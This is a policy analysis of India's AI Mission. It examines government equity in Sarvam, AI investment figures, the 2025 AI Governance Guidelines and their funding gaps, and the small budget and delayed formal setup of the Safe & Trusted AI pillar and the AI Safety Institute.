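An official quoted by The Economic Times defended the stake as "value capture" for public support. By this reasoning, taxpayers who bear part of a startup's risk should get part of the gain if it succeeds. A plain grant would have left the whole gain with the founders and private investors.

In 2025, before Sarvam had promised to publish its models, Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why taxpayer-subsidised work should stay closed when privately funded startups were free to publish theirs. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar replied that the deal gave Sarvam computing in exchange for equity. Sarvam then agreed to release the models under permissive licences.

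The open models are probably worth more to the public than the shares, because any Indian company or ministry can use them. Even in the best case above, the shares show a paper gain of about Rs 188 crore, less than a fifth of the Mission's reported allocation to BharatGen. Equity of this kind will not pay for the programme, although a few very successful companies could change that.

The objection is that the government now has too many roles in one company. It selected Sarvam, subsidised its computing and may own part of it. It is also a customer, as Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026) says that the company's voice agents collected data from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry. PIB describes a research park around a 20-megawatt data centre that Sarvam is developing with the state of Tamil Nadu. MeitY also writes India's AI governance guidelines.

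If government testers found that a Sarvam model gave farmers dangerous advice on pesticides, publishing the result could lower the value of the government's shares in the company and embarrass the ministry that chose it. A rival startup bidding for GPU time or a public contract might also wonder whether officials would treat it fairly.

Selling the shares would remove only a fairly small part of this conflict of interest. A couple of hundred crore rupees is a trivial sum for the Indian government, and a 1–2% stake gives it little power over a company whose founders hold 38.44%. Officials would have much the same reason to protect Sarvam if the government held no shares, because they have presented it as a national champion.

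India separates ownership from supervision in banking, where the finance ministry manages the government's shares in state-owned banks and the central bank supervises them. The government could likewise give the Sarvam shares to a body outside MeitY, and publish the debenture terms so that other startups know what they would be agreeing to. PIB's reference to "grants and equity" covers sovereign models in general, so the government may take shares in other companies too. Independent testing would do more than moving the shares or publishing the terms, because the reluctance to criticise a chosen company doesn't depend on who holds the shares.

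### Public money beside private money

In October 2026, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* compared private AI investment in the two countries. The figures match the totals for 2013 to 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. They cover venture capital and similar financing of AI companies and exclude government money.

Over that period American companies raised 49 times as much as Indian ones. In 2025 alone they raised 70 times as much ($285.9 billion against $4.1 billion), even though it was India's best year yet. Indian companies had raised $1.2 billion in 2024, according to World Bank data reported in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026).

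The Mission's five-year budget of $1.25 billion, at the 2024 exchange rate, is less than a third of what private investors put into Indian AI in 2025. By the end of that year the Mission had spent only roughly $30 million, so including government money would barely change India's total AI investment. It would change China's total much more. Stanford HAI cites an estimate of $184 billion in state-backed funds for Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

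Stanford HAI's totals also leave out most of what large companies spend on their own data centres. IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) adds up pledges by Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the next few years. The total probably overstates AI spending because it includes all $48 billion of Amazon's planned investment in India, and Amazon has earmarked just over $21 billion of that for AI and cloud infrastructure. Counting only that part lowers the total to about $54 billion, still more than 40 times the Mission's outlay.

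Private money is reaching fewer startups. Indian AI companies raised $1.6 billion in equity funding in the first nine months of 2026, almost double the total for the same period of 2025, according to figures from the data company Tracxn reported in IANS's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026). The ten largest rounds made up 90% of the total. Only 24 companies raised funds for the first time, down from 60, and seed funding fell 42% to $69.2 million. Tracxn's totals are lower than Stanford HAI's, so the two series can't be combined.

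Sarvam raised 87% of the year's funding for companies that build AI for Indian languages, according to Tracxn data reported in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). Tracxn credits Sarvam with $345 million, more than the $308 million total from Sarvam's two announcements, but the share is above 80% on either figure. All the other companies together raised $54 million. Gnani.AI, another of the Mission's first four choices, raised $4.2 million in a round that closed in July. Government selection has evidently not been enough to attract large investors.

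The unused startup pillar could make a big difference to companies looking for their first crore, without the government having to compete with HCLTech or Nvidia for a share of Sarvam. The pillar is worth about $204 million at the June 2026 exchange rate, nearly three times the seed funding of those nine months. Spread evenly over five years, it would add about $41 million a year to a seed market of roughly $92 million a year.

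Wealthy Indian families may fill some of the funding gap. Business Today's *Indian billionaire family offices ramp up AI bets as funding rises 50%* (2026) puts their AI investments at around $760 million in 2026. Young companies also need customers. A startup fund could keep more of them in business while they look for buyers, but it would not by itself create demand. In the World Bank survey that Basu describes, 3.5% of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States.

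## The 2025 AI Governance Guidelines and what they ask the Mission to pay for

On 5 November 2025 MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The Guidelines, which are not law, advise companies, regulators and ministries on using AI safely and propose ways to get more people and businesses to use it. They endorse most of what the Mission already funds but have no budget of their own. A company does not have to follow them to receive subsidised computing or model funding, unless its funding agreement requires it.

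### The drafting committee

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee wrote the first draft, and MeitY published it in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 responses. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee to review the responses and write the final version. Balaraman Ravindran, head of the data science and AI department at the engineering institute IIT Madras, chaired it.

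Four of the committee's eleven listed members worked on the Mission. They were Abhishek Singh, who then ran it; Kavita Bhatia, its chief operating officer; Kalika Bali, its adviser on safe and trusted AI; and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, a manager at IndiaAI. The others included two fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think-tank, and a technology lawyer. The people who managed the Mission's money therefore helped to write the framework, and were well placed to connect it to the funding.

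According to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report on the release, the January draft concentrated on reducing the risks of AI, while the final guidelines give more weight to promoting innovation. The committee also dropped much of the draft material that drew on NITI Aayog and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### Seven sutras and six areas

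The committee adapted its seven guiding principles, or sutras, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

1. Trust is the Foundation: people will not use AI widely unless they trust it.
2. People First: humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
3. Innovation over Restraint: all else being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution.
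4. Fairness and Equity: developers should test systems for bias, especially against marginalised communities.
5. Accountability: each company's responsibility should depend on its role, the risk and the care it took.
6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

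Under the last sutra, the committee encourages smaller, "lightweight" models. This is in tension with the Mission's target of building models with more than 100 billion parameters, although eight of the 20 model proposals the Mission has selected are for small models.

The committee then makes 34 recommendations in six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The recommendations in the first two areas are mostly about spreading AI. They call for more data and computing power, more training, and AI built on India's public digital systems, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payment network.

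The guidelines list six kinds of AI risk: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, disruption of the AI supply chain, loss of human control, and threats to national security. They recommend that India develop its own classification of these risks, based on evidence of actual harm. To collect that evidence, they propose a national database of AI incidents that draws on smaller ones run by regulators and other authorised bodies. Companies would be encouraged to report their own failures in confidence and without fear of penalties.

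To guard against loss of control, the committee recommends that a person be able to review or override an AI system at critical points. It accepts that this won't work for systems such as high-speed trading programs, which act faster than anyone can follow, and suggests automatic cut-offs for them instead.

An action plan sorts the proposals into three stages without dates. The short-term tasks include setting up new institutions, developing the risk classification and preparing for the incident database. The medium-term stage covers common standards, a working database and changes to existing laws, and the long-term stage covers new laws for emerging risks.

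### Existing law first

The committee concluded that, on its current assessment of the risks, "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It argued that existing laws cover many of the harms. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be prosecuted under the Information Technology (IT) Act or the criminal code. The data protection act covers training a model on personal data without consent, and consumer law covers false claims about what an AI product can do.

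The committee also found gaps in existing law. The IT Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", companies that pass on other people's content, from liability for that content. A chatbot that writes its own answers probably doesn't qualify, so the committee wants Parliament to amend the Act and spell out the duties of developers, deployers and users. AI models that analyse radiology images could also be misused to find out the sex of a foetus, so the committee asks for a review of whether India's law against prenatal sex selection covers this.

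A separate committee under the industry department is handling copyright. It finished a first working paper in December 2025 and said the second would follow in two months, but had not prepared it by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The delay affects the Mission directly because the models it is paying for are trained on large amounts of Indian text. Ravindran's committee noted that the exceptions in current copyright law are limited to non-commercial use and may not cover much of modern AI training.

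The guidelines ask companies to adopt voluntary measures, such as codes of practice, audits and public reports on the risks of their systems. The committee expects regulators to make some of these compulsory as the industry matures.

It also favours "techno-legal" measures, which build legal rules into software. Its main example is DEPA, an Indian system that records a person's consent as a digital token and allows data to be shared only as the token permits. Hindustan Times reported that the data-sharing handbook MeitY launched in October 2026 applies DEPA to AI training. The committee had been cautious about this use, warning that privacy technology can make a model perform worse on some tests and that DEPA does little to control what a model does after training.

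### Who would pay for the recommendations

The Guidelines give no cost estimates for their recommendations and rarely specify which budget should cover them. The table groups the main recommendations by likely payer, based on what the Mission already funds and which bodies the committee puts in charge.

| Recommendation | Likely payer | Money or body involved |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, including for safety tests | The Mission | Compute Capacity, Rs 4,563.36 crore |
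| More Indian datasets, and datasets for testing fairness | The Mission | AIKosh, Rs 199.55 crore |
| More training in smaller cities and vocational institutes | The Mission | FutureSkills, Rs 882.94 crore |
| Safety research, draft standards and testing methods | The Mission | Safe & Trusted AI, Rs 20.46 crore |
| A national database of AI incidents | Other budgets | No agency named to run it |
| Training for officials, regulators and police | Other budgets | Ministries and states |
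| Enforcement in finance, telecoms, health and other fields | Other budgets | Existing regulators |
| Tax rebates and loans for small businesses that adopt AI | Other budgets | Finance ministry and public lenders |
| Supervised trials of new AI products | Other budgets | Probably the regulator for each field |
| A governance group and an expert committee | Little public cost | Mainly staff time |
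| A review of existing laws, and a circular listing those that apply to AI | Little public cost | Mainly staff time |
| Voluntary codes, risk reports and complaint channels | Little public cost | Companies bear the cost |

The first three rows mostly describe work that the Cabinet had already funded in March 2024. Only two of the 34 recommendations name the Mission or one of its bodies. One is that the government "empower" the Mission, along with ministries, regulators and states, to spread the use of AI. The other is that the AI Safety Institute, the Mission's research and testing body, receive "adequate resources", but it includes no figure.

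Most of the new work for the Mission therefore falls under Safe & Trusted AI, its smallest pillar, which has 0.2% of the outlay. The committee lists ten functions for the institute, from promoting tools that detect bias to representing India abroad. In his foreword, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, wrote that the success of every Mission pillar depends on Safe & Trusted AI.

The national incident database may be the recommendation most at risk of neglect, because it has no budget and the committee does not say who should run it or pay for its staff. The committee suggests using the reporting systems of CERT-In, the government's cyber security agency, but only to monitor weaknesses in AI systems in critical sectors.

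PIB's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (February 2026), lists existing programmes alongside each group of recommendations. For the infrastructure recommendations, it gives the Mission a target of 100,000 GPUs, ten times the Cabinet's original figure, but no cost or date. For those on risk, it lists cyber security agencies and financial regulators, but no Mission spending.

The committee set one approximate deadline, but did not require MeitY to meet it. It wrote that within 9 to 12 months, or between August and November 2026, MeitY "may publish" a schedule for complying with the voluntary measures.

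### What a subsidised company has to do

Suppose a startup trains a medical model on the Mission's subsidised GPUs, and hospital staff give a patient a dangerous dose on the model's advice. Under the Guidelines, the startup should have published a report on the model's risks, and the hospital should have a way for patients to complain. Either could report the case to the incident database, once it exists. All of these steps are voluntary, and the Guidelines do not tie the startup's subsidy to any of them.

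Existing law still applies, whoever paid for the startup's chips. The patient might have a claim under consumer law, for example. Since 2022, CERT-In has also required organisations to report cyber security incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. This would cover an attack on the startup's systems, but not necessarily a model that gave bad advice.

In its call for foundation models, the Mission went a little further than the Guidelines by asking applicants to commit to fairness. But neither the call nor IndiaAI's list of what goes in a GPU proposal includes a safety test. MeitY issued the call and the first GPU tender before the Guidelines committee existed, so neither could have referred to the Guidelines.

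MeitY has had later opportunities to set stricter terms. It opened its fourth round of bidding for GPU suppliers on 6 November 2025, the day after it released the Guidelines, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. It has also picked eight more model proposals since then, and its funding agreements with those teams could include stricter terms than the call for proposals.

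The clearest conditions on model funding are financial. MeitY told the Standing Committee that it would cover all of model builders' computing costs and provide further funding worth up to 25% of those costs. It said a grant would cover 40% of the computing costs, and the government would take the other 60% as equity at later funding rounds. These terms would explain the conflicting reports about Sarvam, since a 40% grant matches its official subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore and equity for the other 60% fits the reported government stake of 1–2%.

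The Guidelines give the same 40:60 split but apply it to support covering at most 25% of computing costs. On that basis, Sarvam's grant would have been under Rs 25 crore, so the version MeitY gave the Standing Committee fits the subsidy figure much better. In either version, the company gives up some equity in return for public support, and the description of the terms does not mention a safety test.

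The committee came closest to linking money with good conduct in its list of incentives for voluntary measures. It suggested government certificates, technical help, access to supervised trials, and venture capital for companies that take a responsible approach. It did not say who would provide the capital. The Mission's startup pillar, which has no investment fund yet, is an obvious candidate, and MeitY could write a preference for such companies into the rules before the first investment.

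A condition on computing support would be relatively easy to apply because most of the compute subsidy goes to a few model builders. MeitY could require a published safety test from those teams and exempt hundreds of small users. The cost to a company like Sarvam would probably be low, since it already does some safety testing.

One reasonable objection is that another approval step could slow down a programme that already struggles to spend its money. Another is that the AI Safety Institute may not have the staff to check the results. The public might also learn little from a poorly designed test. MeitY could avoid most of the delay by asking for the results when a model is released, not when the team applies for GPUs. The Mission's cancer-care challenge already makes evidence a condition of its grants.

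### The Governance Group and its expert committee

Ravindran's committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. PIB's explainer still listed both bodies as recommendations in mid-February 2026.

By late April the government had formed the group under the name Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, as Aryan reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026). The expert committee is a separate body with members from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and industry. The original plan had also called for experts in law, public administration and national security.

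The new name reflects a wider role. Officials told Aryan they expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering every AI company operating in India. They also expected it to direct most funding to a few uses of AI in healthcare, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, and to plan retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk.

If the officials meant the Mission's money, this would be a major change. The applications pillar has 6.6% of the outlay, while compute and foundation models together have 63%. But this is only what unnamed officials expected, and the Cabinet would probably have to approve such a large shift between pillars.

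A group that deals with both funding and law could make safety a condition of support, which the Guidelines did not do. But its economic role could also discourage scrutiny, because a body that has promised results from AI in hospitals within 18 months has a reason not to look too closely for problems there.

### The link to Viksit Bharat 2047

In the preface to the Guidelines, the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, calls AI a "force multiplier" for reaching the goal of a developed India by 2047. That goal doesn't appear in the recommendations or the action plan. The action plan gives no numbers for the outcomes it lists, such as "improved societal trust".

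PIB mentions Viksit Bharat in its explainer's key points, introduction and conclusion, each time as a vision or aspiration. It gives no target for how much the Mission's spending should improve any indicator, such as income per person or the quality of public services.

The closest available figures are in MeitY's evidence to the Standing Committee, where the ministry said AI was expected to add $967 billion to the Indian economy by 2035, and $450–500 billion to GDP by 2025. These forecasts cover all AI activity, including that of private companies, so they don't isolate the Mission's contribution. The 2025 forecast was already out of date when the committee published it in March 2026, and the committee did not ask whether it had come true.

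The committee's report also mixes up these figures. One passage describes the $967 billion as 10% of India's target of a $5 trillion economy, when it would be 19%. The $500 billion forecast is the one that equals 10%.

Measuring a link would require outcomes tied much more directly to the spending. For example, MeitY could count the farmers who use an AI tool that the Mission funded, compare their harvests with those of similar farmers who do not use it, and weigh the gain against the cost. The Governance Group's plan for measurable results in farming, health and education could produce such evidence by late 2027.

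### The case for restraint in regulation

At the launch, Ravindran said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want the framework to seem like "something that throttles AI adoption in India", LexisNexis reported. His argument has some merit in a country where few companies pay for AI. India could lose a great deal if farmers and patients had to wait years for useful tools, and small startups would struggle more than large foreign companies to pay for lawyers and audits.

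The committee also gives practical reasons for a voluntary code. Officials can revise one faster than Parliament can amend a law, and experience with it can show which rules should be compulsory. India has no single regulator for new technologies, and the committee acknowledges that existing regulators have limited capacity. A demanding law might achieve little if they could not enforce it.

Read literally, "innovation over restraint" means preferring responsible innovation only when all else is equal, so regulators remain free to act when one option carries more risk. In practice, an official who wants a new rule also has to show why it is needed, because the committee advises regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary.

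One weakness of voluntary measures is that they work best on companies already inclined to behave well. A fraudster who makes deepfakes, for example, will not publish a transparency report. PIB concedes in its explainer that the current voluntary frameworks cannot be enforced, and that it is not clear enough how liability should be divided among developers, deployers and users. The government has already gone further on deepfakes, and PIB lists 2026 amendments to the IT rules that give platforms less time to remove harmful AI-generated content.

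The committee wants risk rules to reflect harms that have occurred in India, as recorded in the incident database. But the database is a medium-term task with no budget, and reporting to it would be voluntary. If few companies report, officials could mistake a lack of data for a lack of harm. A system that waits for incidents before it acts is also poorly suited to rare but severe risks, such as loss of control.

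### What the parliamentary committee recommended

The Standing Committee's twenty-seventh report, on AI, went to Parliament on 30 March 2026. The committee asked the government to "explore the possibility" of a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, but did not directly recommend one. PRS's *Standing Committee Report Summary* describes the recommendation in nearly the same words.

The committee was therefore asking the government to study a law aimed at misuse. Its examples of misuse were financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, and it was especially concerned about women and children. Such a law might not cover how companies train or test their models. The committee also suggested considering age limits for certain platforms.

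Elsewhere in the report, the Standing Committee hoped that Parliament would soon pass a Digital India Act. The home ministry had told the committee that the government was drafting the act to replace the IT Act and create a new legal framework for AI. Replacing the IT Act would go further than the Guidelines, which propose amending it. The difference suggests that parts of the government were not working from the same plan.

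The committee did not ask MeitY to attach safety conditions to the Mission's funding in any of its 29 numbered paragraphs of observations and recommendations. It described the Guidelines and the model subsidies at length, but in separate paragraphs, and mainly asked for an update on each.

The government replies to such reports with a formal statement of the action it has taken. Its public position has moved towards the committee's and then beyond it. When MeitY released the Guidelines, Krishnan said there were no immediate plans for an AI law but that the government would act quickly if the need became urgent. By July 2026, he was saying India might need one as the risks evolved, according to Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026).

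On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the time had come to regulate AI, Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported. He promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would focus on safety, deepfakes and skills, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He added that legislation alone would not be enough and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

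This is a quick reversal, though the Guidelines allowed for it by leaving new laws to the long term. The law firm JSA had already read them that way in *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), where it told clients to treat the framework as a "strategic window" for regulating themselves before binding rules arrived.

The consultation paper was delayed, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed this to recent advances in AI. Rapid progress is a fair reason to rethink a draft, but the same reason will apply next year. After the paper comes out, a bill would still have to go through consultation, drafting and Parliament. MeitY could add a safety test to its next funding agreements without waiting for the paper or a bill.

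## Money for responsible AI and the AI Safety Institute

IndiaAI has chosen 13 projects under Safe & Trusted AI, the Mission's smallest pillar, most of them run by universities. The pillar is also meant to support the AI Safety Institute, a research and testing body that the government announced in January 2025 but had not formally set up by October 2026.

### The pillar's budget

The Cabinet allocated Rs 20.46 crore over five years to the responsible AI pillar, a fifth of what it allocated for the Mission's overheads. The amount was unchanged in the February 2026 parliamentary reply that veda.ng cites.

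Spending by pillar is unpublished, so there is no figure for what the projects have cost, but the outlay limits how much they could receive. If the whole outlay went to the 13 projects, they would get an average of Rs 1.57 crore each, or about $165,000 at the June 2026 exchange rate. The real average is probably lower, because the outlay also has to cover checklists, guidelines and at least some of the institute's work.

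### Thirteen projects

MeitY named the first eight projects in its December 2024 reply to the Rajya Sabha. Ten days earlier, IndiaAI had opened a second round, which drew more than 400 proposals. It chose five and announced them on 7 October 2025, ten months after the round opened, according to Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

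| Round | Project | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Making generative models forget chosen training data ("machine unlearning") | IIT Jodhpur |
| 2024 | Artificial data to reduce bias in datasets | IIT Roorkee |
| 2024 | Reducing bias in healthcare AI | NIT Raipur |
| 2024 | Explainable AI that protects privacy, for security uses | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology |
| 2024 | Machine learning that protects privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
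| 2024 | Tools to assess a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| 2024 | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| 2024 | Track-LLM, a framework for testing language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| 2025 | Saakshya, a deepfake detector | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras |
| 2025 | AI Vishleshak, which detects deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic service |
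| 2025 | Real-time detection of faked voices | IIT Kharagpur |
| 2025 | Measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab and Karya |
| 2025 | Anvil, which tests generative AI for security flaws | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad |

Some of these projects include a partner that is likely to be the first user. Himachal Pradesh's forensic service could try AI Vishleshak on real evidence. The Telecommunication Engineering Center, a partner in three of the 2024 projects, writes technical standards for the telecoms department. It could include a fairness test that works in an official standard, which would be much harder for a university working alone to achieve.

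Three of the five projects in the second round were on deepfakes, which fits the harms Indian officials worry about most. The Guidelines also list loss of human control among six kinds of AI risk, but none of the 13 project titles mentions it.

MeitY set a target of eight ethical AI tools for the year to March 2026. In the last fortnight of that year, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described tools and frameworks as under development. Some may have been finished by then, but it looks doubtful that all eight were.

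In October 2026 the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, again put the number of projects at 13, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The two rounds had already produced 13 a year earlier, so the portfolio had apparently not grown. His reported remarks did not describe any results.

### What two of the projects should produce

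MeitY and the Press Information Bureau announced the projects by title and applicant, without grant amounts, deadlines or promised outputs. That makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for results, but two of the projects show what the pillar could deliver.

IIT Jodhpur's project on machine unlearning addresses a problem that data protection law creates for model builders. If a patient withdraws consent after a hospital's records have been used to train a model, the hospital can delete its file. But training has already adjusted billions of the model's parameters, and no single parameter holds the patient's record.

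The sure way to remove the record is to retrain the model without it. Repeating the final training runs of Sarvam's two models to delete one record would take roughly 7 lakh GPU-hours, or about Rs 10 crore at the panel's six-month price for H100s, which is half the pillar's five-year outlay. Unlearning methods try to get nearly the same result with a little extra training that makes the model worse at reproducing the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities.

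Proving that knowledge has been removed from a model is difficult. The model may stop answering the obvious question but still give the answer when someone rephrases the question or trains the model further. A useful output from IIT Jodhpur would therefore include a test for leftover knowledge as well as a method for removing it.

The project by Digital Futures Lab and Karya is closer to something a ministry could use. It aims to create a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring method) for gender bias in farming advice and release it as a "digital public good". A simple version would ask a model the same question about a loan or a tractor twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compare the answers. The Mission could try it on Sarvam, a company it subsidises, whose voice agents have already collected data from farmers.

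The farming benchmark may not exist yet. At the October event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". If he was right, and if he counts a test of bias as a test of safety, the benchmark had not appeared a year after its selection, though a year is not long for a project that has to collect questions from farmers. His complaint is hard to dismiss as an outsider's, because his institute runs one of the 13 projects and leads another.

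### An institute without a formal start

Before the government decided to set up an AI safety institute, Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think-tank, argued that one would give the Safe & Trusted AI pillar expertise and institutional backing. India had also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and joined the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024, two international statements on AI safety that endorsed the idea of such institutes.

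The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, according to *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from NeGD, the government's e-governance division. MeitY invited proposals for foundation models the same day. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) explained that the institute would have a "hub and spoke" structure. The Mission would incubate the hub, and universities and companies would join it and take on projects under the Safe & Trusted AI pillar.

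A call for partners followed, with a deadline of 9 June 2025. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the call was open to universities, startups, larger companies, legal entities and government agencies. Each partner has to set up an AI Safety Institute "cell". According to IndiaAI, the hub assigns work to the cells and can reassign it as needs change.

To test whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice in Tamil, for instance, the hub could ask a cell at a university with Tamil-speaking doctors to write the questions and another with GPU experience to run them. This is a cheap way to start because the partners already employ the researchers. It also suits India, whose constitution lists 22 languages, because no single laboratory is likely to have fluent testers in all of them.

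The structure has two weaknesses. First, testing a new model before its release requires people who can drop other work for several weeks, which professors with classes to teach can't always do. Second, the hub is part of the Mission, which also funds the models the hub would test. Some partners could also have an interest in the results, since the call was open to companies, and Indian universities are building models with the Mission's money.

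Official descriptions of the institute's progress are not fully consistent. In March 2026, New India Samachar described it as already working on AI safety. In October, Business Standard reported that the Mission intended to add projects "following the formal constitution" of the institute, which means the institute had not been formally constituted 20 months after the announcement. Six days earlier, Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The most likely explanation is that IndiaAI has been running projects and recruiting partners under the institute's name before formally establishing it.

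The delay also affects the accounts. The budget table in the report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology shows Parliament that the Data Protection Board, which had spent nothing, got Rs 10 crore for 2026–27, but it does not show how much the institute got.

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. That was about Rs 1,000 crore at the time, or some 50 times the Indian pillar's five-year outlay. The comparison is rough, because the British taskforce was also meant to help the country adopt AI, India's pillar pays mostly for outside research, and British salaries are much higher. These differences do not come close to explaining a 50-fold gap, though India may not need to match Britain's testing of the most advanced models if it can use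 the results.

India could add evidence that other countries are unlikely to collect. In late September 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Those audits will probably not check whether a model's safeguards hold in a language such as Santali. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat said that an Indian commitment should ensure that AI works reliably across local languages and cultures, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026).

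Shrivastava wants India to join international talks on AI safety rules rather than leave them to the United States and China, which agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. India would have more to offer in such talks if its AI Safety Institute had published tests that other governments used.

### The regulators behind the Guidelines

The Guidelines rely on existing laws, so bodies outside the Mission are responsible for much of the work of governing AI. The table shows the budgets (in Rs crore) of four items under MeitY that relate to AI governance, taken from the Standing Committee's report. All four cover far more than AI.

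| Body or scheme | Spent in 2024–25 | Revised estimate, 2025–26 | Spent by 31 December 2025 | Asked for, 2026–27 | Budget estimate, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Board | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| CERT-In, the cyber security agency | 254.88 | 277.00 | 229.64 | 330.00 | 269.00 |
| STQC, which tests and certifies electronics and software | 120.66 | 160.00 | 80.78 | 230.00 | 169.00 |
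| Cyber security projects | 210.99 | 600.00 | 251.38 | 1,500.00 | 790.00 |

The Data Protection Board is the most worrying case. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023 and gave the board power to investigate complaints and fine companies. The Guidelines rely on this act to control AI training on personal data. But the government did not issue the detailed rules until 13 November 2025, a week after the Guidelines, and MeitY told the committee in early 2026 that the board was still "being constituted".

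The act's consent duties and individual rights take effect even later, in May 2027, so a person who found their medical records in a model's training data that winter could not yet have relied on them. The board's allotment for 2026–27 is Rs 10 crore, twice the previous year's original allotment and half of what the AI safety pillar has for five years. MeitY reasonably attributed the earlier lack of spending to the missing rules, and listed staff, expertise and computer systems among the things the board still needed. The new money could pay for a modest start on those.

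CERT-In, by contrast, overspent its revised estimate in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, and had used 83% of its 2025–26 revised estimate by the end of December 2025. Its allotment for 2026–27 is nevertheless Rs 8 crore below the 2025–26 revised estimate. CERT-In told the committee through MeitY that it urgently needed more people, partly to deal with emerging technologies. The finance ministry has approved 214 new posts, 192 of them technical.

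AI will probably add to CERT-In's work. In September 2026, ministry sources said companies already had to report AI safety incidents to the authorities, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They presumably meant, at least in part, CERT-In's rule that cyber security incidents must be reported within six hours. Even if officials extended that rule to cover a chatbot that steers women away from farm loans, CERT-In's engineers would not be the right people to investigate it.

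STQC could become the country's AI testing service, at least for routine checks. It already runs a network of laboratories and certifies government software. MeitY told the committee that STQC needed about Rs 56.6 crore for tools to test information technology and emerging technologies, nearly three times the outlay of the Safe & Trusted AI pillar. The list of planned purchases does not show how much of this would go on testing AI. STQC will buy the tools in stages as its budget allows, and its budget is Rs 61 crore less than it asked for. It has also lost many staff to retirement and was hiring 102 scientific assistants.

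### Whether Rs 20.46 crore is too little

Critics can argue that the pillar's budget is too small for the ten functions that the Guidelines give the institute. Spread evenly, the outlay is about Rs 4.1 crore a year. If an experienced engineer costs Rs 40 lakh a year, including equipment and office space, the annual outlay would pay for ten engineers and leave almost nothing for the 13 projects.

Defenders of the pillar's outlay usually argue that research and rules cost much less than chips. They are right about the computing needed for testing. Running tests on all 20 proposed Indian models for a week each, on a machine with eight H100s, would cost about Rs 41 lakh at the portal's price, or 2% of the pillar's outlay. The pool also has plenty of idle chips.

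The main expense is people. If the institute hired ten fluent speakers of each of the 22 listed languages to look for harmful answers, and paid each person Rs 50,000 a month for three months, the round would cost Rs 3.3 crore, excluding analysis of the results. One round a year for five years would use four-fifths of the pillar's money. The institute could save money by starting with the most widely spoken languages, but foreign companies are least likely to have tested the smaller ones.

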